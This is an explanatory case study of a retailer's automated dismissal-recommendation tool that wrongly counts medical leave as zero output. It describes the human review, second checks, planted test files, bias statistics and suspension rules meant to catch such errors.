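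### A retailer's dismissal tool

Suppose a retailer employs 4,000 warehouse pickers. Every month, software calculates how many items each picker averaged per scheduled hour over the past 12 weeks and recommends dismissing those who averaged fewer than 80, usually about 40 people.

The retailer tested the tool and its reviewers before launch, and both did well. Then an update to the rota system stopped medical leave records from reaching the tool. Ana picks 100 items an hour but has just taken three weeks of approved medical leave. The tool counts those weeks as zero, so her 12-week average is (9 × 100 + 3 × 0) ÷ 12 = 75 items an hour, and it recommends her dismissal.

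The reviewer works in HR and has no targets for staffing or warehouse output. She receives the files of the 40 flagged workers mixed with those of 20 unflagged workers just above the cut-off. The files contain no scores or recommendations. Each one lists the worker's weekly output, hours worked according to payroll, equipment faults, work areas, training and past warnings. HR adds the dates of protected leave and any agreed adjustments, but leaves out diagnoses.

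**Her questions.** She writes down a preliminary view of all 60 files, then opens the tool's output. For each flagged worker, she sends the person the figures, talks to them and answers these questions:

- Did they actually work the hours the tool used?
- Could leave, a disability or pregnancy have affected the figures, and did the employer make the agreed adjustments?
- Did faulty equipment, a slow area or poor training lower their output?
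- How has the retailer treated others with similar figures?
- Would dismissal be justified if the tool had recommended nothing?

At 20 minutes for each preliminary view and an hour for each flagged worker, this takes 60 hours a month.

The reviewer has the authority to correct the data, reject the recommendation or choose training instead, without anyone's permission. The warehouse manager can object in writing to the head of HR but can't reverse her decision. She gives reasons for approvals as well as overrides, so approving a recommendation isn't easier than overriding it. Nobody is dismissed if she runs out of time.

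Before any dismissal takes effect, a second reviewer examines every case that involves recent leave, an adjustment or a complaint, plus ten others chosen at random, without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. The second reviewer also checks five of the first reviewer's overrides, since those may be mistaken too. Each month, the retailer plants a few invented files, including one in which leave looks like low output.

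Each month, an analyst compares recommendations and final dismissals by sex, ethnicity, age, disability and recent leave, using the statistical tests described earlier. She combines several months of data for the smaller groups. This month, 200 pickers had recently taken leave and the tool flagged 10 of them, or 5%. It flagged 30 of the other 3,800, or 0.8%. If leave made no difference, only about two of the 40 flagged workers would have taken it recently, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

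**What suspends the tool.** The retailer sets its limits before it sees any results. It stops using the recommendations if:

- the tool flags one group at twice the rate of others and chance is an unlikely explanation;
- the second person disagrees with more than a tenth of the dismissals he checks;
- reviewers miss more than a quarter of the planted errors over six months;
- anyone confirms that the tool counted protected leave as poor performance.

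The numbers are a matter of judgement, and another employer might choose stricter ones. A single confirmed leave error is enough to trigger action because the same fault will probably affect other people. The head of HR then halts all pending dismissals based on the tool and reopens every case since the rota update, including those of people who have already left. Managers deal with poor performance without the tool until the vendor has fixed it and the retailer has tested it again.

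For every case, the retailer keeps the file as the reviewer saw it, the tool's version and output, her preliminary view, the sources she opened, the worker's reply, the final decision and both people's reasons. It also keeps the monthly statistics, the results of the planted files and a record of any decision to suspend or restart the tool. Medical details stay in a separate HR file.

Several of these measures would catch Ana's case, but they would not all do so before she lost her job:

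| Measure | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Comparing the score with the scanner log | No. The log also shows three weeks without work, although this check might satisfy SB 947's duty to corroborate. |
| An explanation of the score | Not by itself. It could point to the three empty weeks but not the reason for them. |
| Judging before seeing the score | Only if the file includes her leave dates or the hours she actually worked. |
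| The HR leave record | Yes, before the decision, if the reviewer compares it with the weeks the tool counted. |
| A conversation with Ana | Yes, before the decision, if she sees the weekly figures. |
| The second person's check | Yes, because he examines every case involving leave. A random ten out of 30 proposed dismissals would include hers only a third of the time. |
| Planted errors | No, but they would show whether reviewers tend to miss this kind of mistake. |
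| The override rate | No. |
| Monthly statistics by leave status | They would reveal the pattern and lead the retailer to her case, possibly after her dismissal. |
| An appeal | Yes, if she makes one, but after she has lost her job. |
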